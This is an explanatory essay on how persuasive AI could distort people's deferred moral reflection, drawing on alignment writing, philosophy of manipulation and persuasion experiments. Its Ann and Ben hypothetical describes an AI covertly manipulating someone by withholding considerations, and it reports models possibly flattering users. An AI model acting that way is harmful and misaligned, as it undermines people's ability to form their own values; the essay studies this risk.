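# AI persuasion and manipulation as a threat to AI-assisted moral reflection

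## Why would anyone leave moral questions for later, and how could persuasion spoil the plan?

Moral reflection is thinking, learning and talking, alone or with others, to find out what one should value and do. Some researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI expect people to do much of it after such AI arrives, and with its help. Their plan is to first build AI systems that reliably do what their users want, and to leave the large moral questions until people have more time, more knowledge and better tools. But the same systems may also be very good at persuasion, which here means any attempt to change what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them. A person who puts off a moral question can be influenced until they settle it, and many of the AI systems around them will serve someone else.

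People might leave moral questions for later mostly because the questions are hard and a great deal could depend on the answers. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to value futures that contain different numbers of people. Totalists think a population's value depends only on the sum of its members' welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life makes things better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the largest sum comes from an enormous number of lives barely worth living, the critical-level theorist's ideal future might hold something like 1% of the value that a totalist thinks possible, and the totalist's ideal future might be actively bad by the critical-level theorist's standard. The 1% figure is a guess. Philosophers who spend their careers on such questions have not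 settled them, so a civilisation that picked an answer early could pick badly.

A bad choice would matter less if people could always reverse it. The worry is lock-in, which means making a view or value so hard to revise that later reflection can no longer change it. For example, someone who orders a powerful and durable AI system to pursue today's moral opinions forever has more or less locked them in.

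Bentham's Bulldog also wants to avoid locking in present values, but thinks people are unlikely to find the right answers to moral questions and might well ignore them if an AI supplied them. On this view, people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values when the arguments warrant it, whereas those who favour deferral want people to keep making those decisions. But Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control only after a period in which people still decide, in consultation with AI. Persuasive AI could mislead people during that period too, including about whether to hand over control.

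### AI that does what its user wants

Leaving moral questions for later requires a kind of AI that people can safely live with in the meantime. The usual candidate is AI that fits a definition of alignment from Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI system aligned with an operator if the system is trying to do what the operator wants. This property is now called intent alignment, and the person or group whose wishes the system serves is called its principal.

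The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal actually prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what the principal wanted. Christiano allowed for moral mistakes in the same way. An aligned system would try to work out which action is right and, like a human, might fail. He focused on how to get AI to try, and left aside the question of what is right.

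Intent alignment leaves open what people should want. An intent-aligned system helps its principal whether the principal wants to protect animals or to farm them on an unheard-of scale. If the principal doesn't know what they want, a system that is trying to do what they want has reason to ask questions, help them think and avoid closing off options in the meantime. This makes deferral look possible. But the definition of intent alignment is also weakest here, as Christiano admitted when he described "what H wants" (H being the operator) as even more problematic than the notion of trying. Someone who is still rethinking their moral views may have no settled wants for an AI system to discover.

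Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a long-standing contributor to AI safety, objected soon after the definition appeared that it was too narrow. He thought it obscured urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other people's AI. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to set priorities, but he kept his because he thought these problems were different enough to need separate work.

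### Letting the machines compete while people think

Christiano sees intent alignment as one step towards a larger aim, which he calls decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean moral reflection in a broad sense, which covers thinking about what we want, learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He objects that competition shapes the people who engage in it. It rewards communities for being able to win, for delegating to whichever AI is available first and for adopting whichever ideology spreads best, none of which has much to do with what they would believe if they thought it over.

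One remedy would be for two rivals to agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want and resolved their differences. This would be demanding, because they would have to halt both military conflict and any economic development that could give one of them an edge later. A pause would also redistribute power by making existing AI and armies less valuable, so those who stand to lose would resist it. Christiano does not dismiss the idea, but he wants something that could work in the meantime.

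Under decoupling, the rivals keep competing but try to prevent the contest from affecting what they conclude. Without AI this works only up to a point, because decades of fighting would change two people before they sat down to think. With intent-aligned AI, each could leave the contest to machines that earn money, wage any wars and keep their principal safe. Eventually the principals' own efforts would be so small compared with their machines' that they could stop taking part and lose nothing. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use the resources the systems had gathered.

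The deferral period is the time when people have AI systems that serve them but have not yet settled the large moral questions they put off. Christiano first imagined it lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but then doubted whether that was realistic. He still thought the process should be slow, because the kinds of moral change that people know and trust involve many people talking, adjusting their norms a little at a time, and raising children who adjust them again.

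The arrangement depends on an assumption that Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that whatever an AI system with fixed goals of its own could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that they can later use for any purpose. If this is true, people can stay undecided without losing much influence. Otherwise, control of the future will go to those who didn't wait.

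Dai doubted it because real people make all sorts of mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI system that respects its principal's wishes will go along with those mistakes, and other AI systems will be around to take advantage of them. Christiano replied that he too was worried about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Quite possibly, it would seem like a good idea because somebody had talked them into it.

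Not every question can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that some challenges will arrive before any aligned superintelligence exists to help with them, and that agreements to share power may be feasible only before then. Christiano made a related point that two parties who do not yet know which of them will end up more powerful have good reason to promise each other fair treatment, but lose that reason once the outcome is clear. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, the outcome may become clear before they agree on anything.

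Decoupling also has a drawback even when it succeeds, because competition is a crude check on bad thinking. A community with terrible habits of reasoning normally loses ground to communities with better ones. In a fully decoupled world, it keeps its whole share of the future and can use it for something that no one would want if they saw it clearly. Christiano finds this scary but favours decoupling on balance. Decoupling does make persuasion more dangerous, because people who have been talked into a foolish view have less reason to reconsider it when their AI shields them from every practical consequence of holding it.

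### The gap in the plan

Christiano lists several reasons why people need to talk to others to deliberate well. They have to reconcile conflicting desires, and other people have experience that they lack. The best case for a view often comes from someone who holds it, and contact with others also helps keep people sane. But he observes that a rival can exploit any of these conversations. Someone who wants a particular result can filter what they say, mislead, or play on the other person's fears and biases. Persuasion is therefore part of both deliberation and competition, and there is no obvious way to separate the two while people continue to deliberate.

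Christiano does not think intent alignment solves this problem, and he is not sure anything solves it cleanly. An intent-aligned system does what its principal wants, so someone who can change what the principal wants has no need to outfight or outspend the system. It will hand over the resources it controls once the principal asks, and a more obedient system would only carry out the altered wish more faithfully. Christiano suggests that people might deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate one another, but he expects a messy outcome either way.

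In 2021 Dai estimated that people would lose well over half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, for instance by falling for bad ideas and then having their AI lock them in. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10% to failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Neither figure is based on measurement. They differ mainly because Christiano expects most people to recover from bad ideas eventually, having seen little evidence of societies sliding back for good, while Dai wanted to know what would make them recover. The question remains open in more recent work. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists the spread of false but catchy ideas, and early decisions that bind later generations, as things that could stop people from converging on a correct morality they would otherwise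 reach.

### Corruption by accident and on purpose

Dai distinguished two ways in which AI could damage people's values, and they call for different defences.

A person's own AI could spoil the plan by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and an adversary can construct inputs that fool them. Dai suspects that human values have similar weak spots. If so, a well-meaning assistant could trigger them unintentionally. It might give the person more power than their moral development can keep up with, or, when asked in good faith for the best argument on a moral question, produce one that is extremely convincing but wrong. Both the person and the assistant would welcome discovering the error, if they could.

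Other parties could deliberately use AI to distort people's moral reflection. When many AI systems serve different principals, each principal has something to gain from shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, and may gain even when the others lose more. The people targeted then face an opponent who can see which defences work and try something else. Intent alignment does not remove this danger, because the manipulating AI may be doing exactly what its principal intends.

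Dai has kept returning to AI manipulation and persuasion. His November 2025 list of problems he has tried to make clear to others, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes "intentional and unintentional manipulation" of humans by AI. His 2026 interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* also covered AI "superpersuasion".

### Ann and Ben

To distinguish the two dangers, suppose that Ann controls a share of the resources that will shape the long-run future. She is unsure how much the interests of animals count and has decided to leave the question for later. In the meantime, her AI system manages her share, keeps her safe and avoids commitments that would make it hard to act on whatever she decides. This is how Christiano hoped the deferral period would work.

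Ben wants Ann to conclude that animals count for nothing. He may have plans for her share that any concern for animals would rule out, or he may sincerely think such concern is a sentimental mistake. His AI serves him faithfully. It can write to Ann, talk to her friends, or find out which considerations move her and present only those. It can do all this without breaking into anything or lying. If it succeeds, Ann will instruct her own AI accordingly, and her AI will obey her just as Ben's obeys him. She may even tell it not to raise the subject again, which would nearly lock in her view.

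Ann would still face some risk without Ben. She might ask her own assistant to help her think about animals, and it might give her an appealing argument with a flaw that neither of them can detect. This danger is accidental, but it can combine with the danger from Ben if her assistant searches for good arguments and finds some that Ben's AI planted for it to find.

Ben may be right about animals, but Ann should be troubled that she could have ended up agreeing with him even if he were wrong. Following the idea of decoupling, she can roughly check for this by asking whether she would have reached the same conclusion if Ben had owned a weaker AI. The check is only rough because a stronger AI will also find better honest arguments, which Ann would want to hear. She wants to keep out manipulation, meaning persuasion by means that she would reject on reflection, though philosophers disagree about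 where manipulation begins.

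## What separates manipulation from fair moral argument?

Ann cannot protect herself from Ben's AI by refusing all persuasion, because she needs other people's arguments to think well about animals. Any defence therefore depends on distinguishing manipulation from fair argument. Philosophers have proposed many ways to do this, but they disagree even about a fairly ordinary case.

Suppose ten true considerations bear on how much animals count. Six suggest they count for little or nothing, and four suggest they count for a great deal. Ben's AI knows all ten but tells Ann only the six. It explains them accurately, doesn't flatter or threaten her, and never claims the list is complete. Ann thinks carefully about what she heard and concludes that animals count for nothing. She may be wrong, since the four could easily outweigh the six.

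Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define rational persuasion as an open appeal to reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation as persuasion that covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. But they concede that there may be no clear line between the two. They give the example of using facts selectively to support a case, as Ben's AI has done.

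### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then Ben's AI didn't manipulate Ann, because she reasoned about everything she heard. Guilt trips and peer pressure wouldn't count as manipulation either, so defenders of this standard usually loosen it. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Ann knows that Ben's AI is trying to change her mind, but she doesn't know about the four missing considerations. Whether the influence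 is hidden seems to depend on how easily she could find them. The charge of manipulation is weak if her own assistant could list them in a minute.

Alan Strudler offers a sharper test, on which an influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. Suppose Ann learned that Ben's AI had deliberately left out four considerations. The AI manipulated her if she would then have suspended judgement, but not if her judgement would have stayed the same because she had taken the AI for Ben's advocate and allowed for that.

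Tests for covertness miss manipulation that happens in the open. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone, for example, is manipulating the parent without hiding anything. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) make the same point about AI in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, using guilt trips as their example. They conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but an unreliable definition of it.

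Other philosophers also define manipulation by its relation to reason, but don't require it to bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. Ben's AI seems manipulative on both accounts, because it chose what to tell Ann based on which way each point would push her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there are many notions of a reason, and that these accounts need to specify which one matters. If animals really count for nothing, Ben could claim that the four considerations were only distractions and that his AI helped Ann respond to the reasons she had.

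Accounts of manipulation as trickery treat it as broader than deception. Someone who deceives Ann gives her a false belief, while someone who manipulates her might give her a false belief, undeserved guilt or misplaced attention. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that attention is faulty when a person dwells too much on what matters less. That could describe Ann, since the six considerations have taken up all her attention. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators knowingly present bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. None of the six is a bad reason, but the step from them to "animals count for nothing" is a faulty argument if weightier considerations remain. Mills's account therefore gives grounds for calling Ben's AI manipulative if it knows this and lets Ann take the list as complete. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives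 a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you, truthfully, about recent crashes.

These philosophers also disagree about whether the influencer's own opinion determines what is faulty. Mills and the early Noggle think it does, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls Noggle's account influencer-centered. By this standard, Ben is not a manipulator if he sincerely thinks the four considerations are sentimental confusions and believes he is sparing Ann a distraction. Jason Hanna and others think the fault must be real, whatever the influencer believes. Ben's sincerity then doesn't excuse him, but nobody can say whether Ann's conclusion is faulty without knowing how much animals count, which is the question she put off. Neither standard suits the deferral period very well. The first excuses zealots, who may be the most determined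 persuaders, and the second depends on answers that people don't yet have.

Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation typically makes people fall short in ways that go against their own interests. This fits salesmen and abusive partners better than moral persuasion. If Ann is manipulated into no longer caring about animals, she can still use her share of the future however she likes, but the animals are harmed. A defence designed to detect only harm to Ann's interests would miss the manipulation.

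Some accounts treat manipulation as pressure. Their typical manipulator is like the physician described by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Ben's AI did nothing like this. But most people who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate, so their view gives no reason to conclude that Ben's AI didn't manipulate Ann. They would have more reason to call the AI manipulative if it repeated its six points every morning until she gave in.

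In 2025, Noggle tried to bring trickery and pressure together by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty mental state, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. This definition helps with the six considerations, because Ann could be making a mistake whatever the truth about animals. She thinks she has heard the main points when she hasn't, so she is more confident than she should be. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, but the case of Ben's AI doesn't depend on that claim.

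Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Instead, he describes several features that make an influence more or less manipulative. One is how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. This may explain why the same six points would seem acceptable from a barrister but shabby from a doctor. If Ben's AI had introduced itself as Ben's advocate, Ann would have had much less reason to complain.

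Ben might reply that every speaker has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the salad. The reply to this defence is the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the bump he chose. Ben's AI also had to be selective, but it didn't have to choose what to say according to what would make Ann agree with Ben.

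### When the persuader is a machine

Many of these accounts depend on what the manipulator knows or intends, which is unclear for an AI system. Carroll and colleagues therefore look for features that researchers might be able to measure. They focus mostly on systems that manipulate people without any human having planned it, but their four features also apply to Ben's AI.

| Feature | Definition | Ben's AI and the six considerations |
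|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training. | Present if training rewarded the system for getting its principal what he wants. |
| Intent | One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. | Present if it left out the four because they would weaken its case. |
| Covertness | The degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. | Partial. Ann knows about the attempt but not about the omission. |
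| Harm | On one proposal, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action. | Unclear, and the harm may fall on animals instead of Ann. |

None of the four is easy to use. A system may not act on an incentive to manipulate, and it could manipulate someone by chance without one. Intent is hard to detect by inspecting a language model's internals, though the model's behaviour gives some evidence. If one of the six considerations began to make Ann more sympathetic to animals, and Ben's AI dropped it to keep her moving towards Ben's view, the AI would be behaving as if it had a plan.

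The intent might also lie with a person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots and European law, suggests that one can impute intent to an AI system from its designers, the product's purpose, its user, or its foreseeable effects. If Ben told his AI to win Ann over, his intention is enough. But suppose he only asked it to talk to her about animals, and it left out whatever he would dislike because it had been trained to please him. Then nobody meant to mislead Ann. Michael Klenk, however, defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether their method reveals reasons to the target, which makes carelessness sufficient. Yet even by this definition, Ben's AI isn't clearly manipulative, because each of the six does reveal a genuine reason. The answer might depend on whether the AI would have used a false consideration if that had worked just as well.

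Judging whether persuasion harmed someone requires a baseline, and every available baseline is contestable. If the baseline is what Ann thought before, all learning counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts" instead, meaning how their views would have changed without the AI system. But natural shifts have no special authority, since Ann might have drifted towards vegetarianism because her friends did, without hearing any arguments.

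Waiting for agreement on what manipulation is may be a mistake. Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. In Ann's case the feature is one-sided selection, and the obvious remedy is for someone who knows the other four considerations, and is willing to share them, to tell her. Hearing them would help her whether or not Ben is sincere and whether or not his AI has intentions. Much of the disagreement among the accounts is about whom to blame, which Ann can set aside if she only wants to think well.

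### Why values are harder than facts

Supplying what is missing works best for facts. Suppose Ben's AI misleads Ann about whether fish feel pain. She can correct the error later using the standards of evidence she already had. But if it persuades her that suffering matters only in beings that can plan for the future, she will see her earlier concern for fish as a mistake and be glad to have been talked out of it.

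Genuine moral learning can look exactly like manipulation. Someone who once accepted slavery and came to oppose it would also regard the old view as a mistake and be grateful for the argument that changed it. A good moral argument may rightly change the values by which a person judges their own change of mind. If the change is judged by the person's old values, no improvement that conflicts with those values can be accepted, but if it is judged by the new ones, any sufficiently thorough manipulation will be approved. Defining manipulation as persuasion by means that the target would reject on reflection doesn't solve this problem, because the target may have to reflect with the values that the persuasion produced.

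*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers an AI system that is trying to serve someone. If the person has stable preferences that they haven't yet worked out, the system can treat those preferences as its target and help the person discover them. But a person's informed preferences may change, and a system that optimises for what the person wants now may then end up shifting or manipulating those wants. The system can avoid this only if someone has drawn a line between legitimate and illegitimate changes.

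Nora Ammann examines this distinction in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on AI alignment. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by the process behind the change, roughly as political philosophers can call an election legitimate without approving of the winner. Two people might both come to care less about animals, one legitimately and the other not. Her main criterion is how far the person determined the change for themselves. Ann did her own thinking, but Ben's AI controlled what she thought about, so she only partly determined her change of mind.

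The criterion has trouble with people who choose to give up control. Ann might freely ask an AI system to make her so certain of a view about animals that she could never reconsider it. She would have determined the change herself, but most people would still find something wrong with it, partly because she could not correct the view if it were mistaken.

The other half of Ammann's claim matters just as much for any defence. An assistant that shut out Ben's AI entirely would keep six true considerations from Ann. An assistant that treated her new opinion as evidence of manipulation would be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sarah Skwire accused two economists of inferring that shoppers had been manipulated largely because the shoppers made choices the economists thought irrational. An assistant could easily treat moral opinions the same way, especially unfashionable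 ones.

People could instead say in advance how they are willing to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from outright manipulation, and emphasises people's preferences about how their preferences change. Ann might say that she wants to change her mind when someone shows her a consideration she had overlooked, but not when they show her half of the considerations and withhold the rest. This standard is steadier than her opinion of animals, because she can keep it whatever she concludes about them. Carroll and colleagues suggest also asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change. But Ann's views about good reasoning can change for good reasons too. She might learn to trust her disgust less, or her intuitions about strange thought experiments more, and a persuader could teach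 her the same lessons for his own purposes.

Researchers who classify real conversations need criteria they can apply today. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people lose control of their own judgement when using language models, separates "value judgment distortion" from "genuine moral learning". Under its rubric, a user has learned if they reflect on the AI's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view authentically represents their values. It also isn't distortion under the rubric if an AI corrects a factual misunderstanding and the user adjusts their values as a result. These rules are sensible for reading a transcript, but Ann would probably pass, because she reflected carefully and feels that her new view is her own. Nothing in her conversation with Ben's AI would alert a reader who didn't already know about the other four considerations.

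### Deliberative polls as a standard

Perhaps neither the old Ann nor the new one should be the judge. Philosophers often appeal to idealised deliberation, the reflection a person would carry out with enough time, knowledge and safety, but nobody can observe it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes an observable substitute, the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study balanced material and discuss it in moderated groups. Under this proposal, there is a provisional case that an AI system's influence is good if talking to it changes people's opinions in much the same way as the poll did. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which way an AI system should move opinion, as long as they agree that the poll was a fair process.

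The researchers preregistered their experiment, recording its design and main questions in advance. They took 65 policy proposals on twelve topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In the experiment, 4,088 participants in the United States gave their opinions on the proposals for one topic, talked with one of six language models, and gave their opinions again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Each participant had a 75% chance of being asked to discuss the assigned topic. Those not asked to discuss it formed a control group and talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

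Participants who discussed their topic moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions about American politics, and 1.30 points for questions about AI chatbots. The main result was that proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This association was statistically significant for political questions (p = 0.02) and chatbot questions (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. The models did not differ significantly overall in how they affected opinions, although participants rated some as more accurate or enjoyable than others.

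The spread of opinion also changed differently in the two settings. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though that rise was not clearly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the models told users what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would have. If so, the models moved average opinion in the same direction as the polls, but in a rather different way.

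*DeliberationBench* accepts that similar results do not show a similar mechanism, and it advises against training models to match the polls. Its experiment also differs from Ann's problem. The researchers asked the models to discuss a topic but did not tell them to persuade anyone. None of the twelve topics is about whose interests count. The proposals in the supplement include eliminating emissions from coal by 2035 and giving every adult $1,000 a month. People's values affect what they think of such policies, but they can also change their minds by learning what a policy would do.

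Ben's AI shows why agreement with a poll isn't enough. Suppose a deliberative poll had presented all ten considerations about animals, and the participants had moved towards Ben's view. Ben's AI would score well because it would move people in the same direction, even though it told them only six. If the participants had moved the other way, Ben's AI would score badly, but so might an honest system that told Ann about an eleventh consideration the organisers had missed, which favoured Ben's view. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that an AI system could improve on a poll like this, and recommend investigating large disagreements one at a time. They also point out that experts have to choose a poll's briefing material and cannot do so from a neutral standpoint. Even a carefully balanced poll about animals would depend on who chose the ten considerations.

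## How far can AI systems change people's minds today, and do moral views move too?

The AI systems in the DeliberationBench experiment only had to discuss a policy with someone, whereas Ben's AI would be trying to persuade. In large experiments, AI systems told to persuade people have outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers. But most of the effect fades within months, and most of the evidence concerns ordinary political questions. The experiments on moral judgments are smaller. They show fairly clearly that AI can change people's verdicts on particular cases, but much less clearly that it can change what people care about.

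### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments concerned ten positions on British policy. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political. The results are in percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale.

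The researchers recruited three groups of human opponents: laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for about an hour and a half on real participants, and could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

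AI beat the laypeople by 8.2 percentage points (pp) and the elite debaters by 4.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who did better than the AI. Their third experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. They moved people by 6.9 pp relative to the control group, and AI beat them by 5.9 pp.

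An older model had done less well against experienced debaters. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 such debaters. It won 51.2% and came sixth out of 21. The comparison is rough, because independent raters judged those debates and the participants weren't trying to change each other's minds.

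### Why the AI systems won

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to help elite debaters catch up with the AI that had beaten them. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against that AI, review their earlier performance and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, elite debaters trailed by 6.0 percentage points without coaching and still trailed by 4.1 points with it.

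Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked better. It normally answered in less than a second and averaged 294 words per message, while the uncoached debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, to the same level as the coached debaters'.

The extra text probably mattered because it contained more claims. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This is only a correlation, since slowing the AI changed its speed,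 length and number of claims together. But human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each additional claim might persuade a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last would be a problem for Ann, who heard six considerations on one side and none on the other, because she can't judge how strong the considerations are from how many there are.

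Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and just as strongly with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation). Participants apparently couldn't tell when claims were false, at least during a conversation with no time to look anything up.

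It is unclear how much of this carries over to moral questions. A system that can produce 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour has an advantage in arguments about British policy, where there are plenty of facts to cite. But a moral claim such as "Suffering matters only in beings that can plan for the future" can't be fact-checked. An argument about it might depend on one or two steps that need slow examination, in which case speed would count for less. On the other hand, if people can't spot false claims about public policy, they may not do much better with bad moral arguments, which fact-checkers can't settle.

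### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. After a conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

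Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and better on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

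Giving a little money to a children's charity is still a moral choice, so this experiment comes closer to moral persuasion than the other three. But it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Most people presumably cared about children already, and the AI told them what their money could do.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Of the people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same positions again, typically ten months after their conversation. People from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and again chose how much to give.

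| Measure | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on policy attitudes | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect on policy attitudes | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0) |

By the follow-up, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they found no sign that the people who returned after talking to AI differed enough from the others to explain AI's remaining lead.

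Earlier follow-ups had stopped at one or two months and found more of the effect intact. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on two studies of political persuasion in which about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs found almost no fading after two months. These studies used different topics and models, so together they don't show how a single effect fades over time. But they suggest that a follow-up at one month can make persuasion look much more permanent than it is.

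The remaining effect of 1.9 percentage points is small, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute to inattention, or to participants telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since neither should last ten months. AI's effects also did not fade faster than those of human persuaders. The researchers had considered that they might, because AI's long, rapid messages could leave people little chance to think of counterarguments.

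The fading of persuasion mostly helps someone who has put off a moral question. If Ben's AI shifted Ann's view today and then left her alone, she would probably drift most of the way back. This protects her only if she can still act on her recovered view. In the donation experiment, the persuasion had worn off by the autumn, but the charity still had the money. Similarly, Ben only needs Ann to agree with him on the day she gives her AI an instruction that she can't take back.

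### What happens to moral judgments

Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence about moral questions. The study used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others rather than trolley problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a stranger online would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

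In the first of three experiments, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a PhD rather than to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. This gap between trust and influence seems common. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

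In the second experiment, half of the 490 participants first used a version of GPT-4o that answered requests for help with nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated it as a poor adviser. But when it then gave them sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as the other half, who received the same advice from a competent version.

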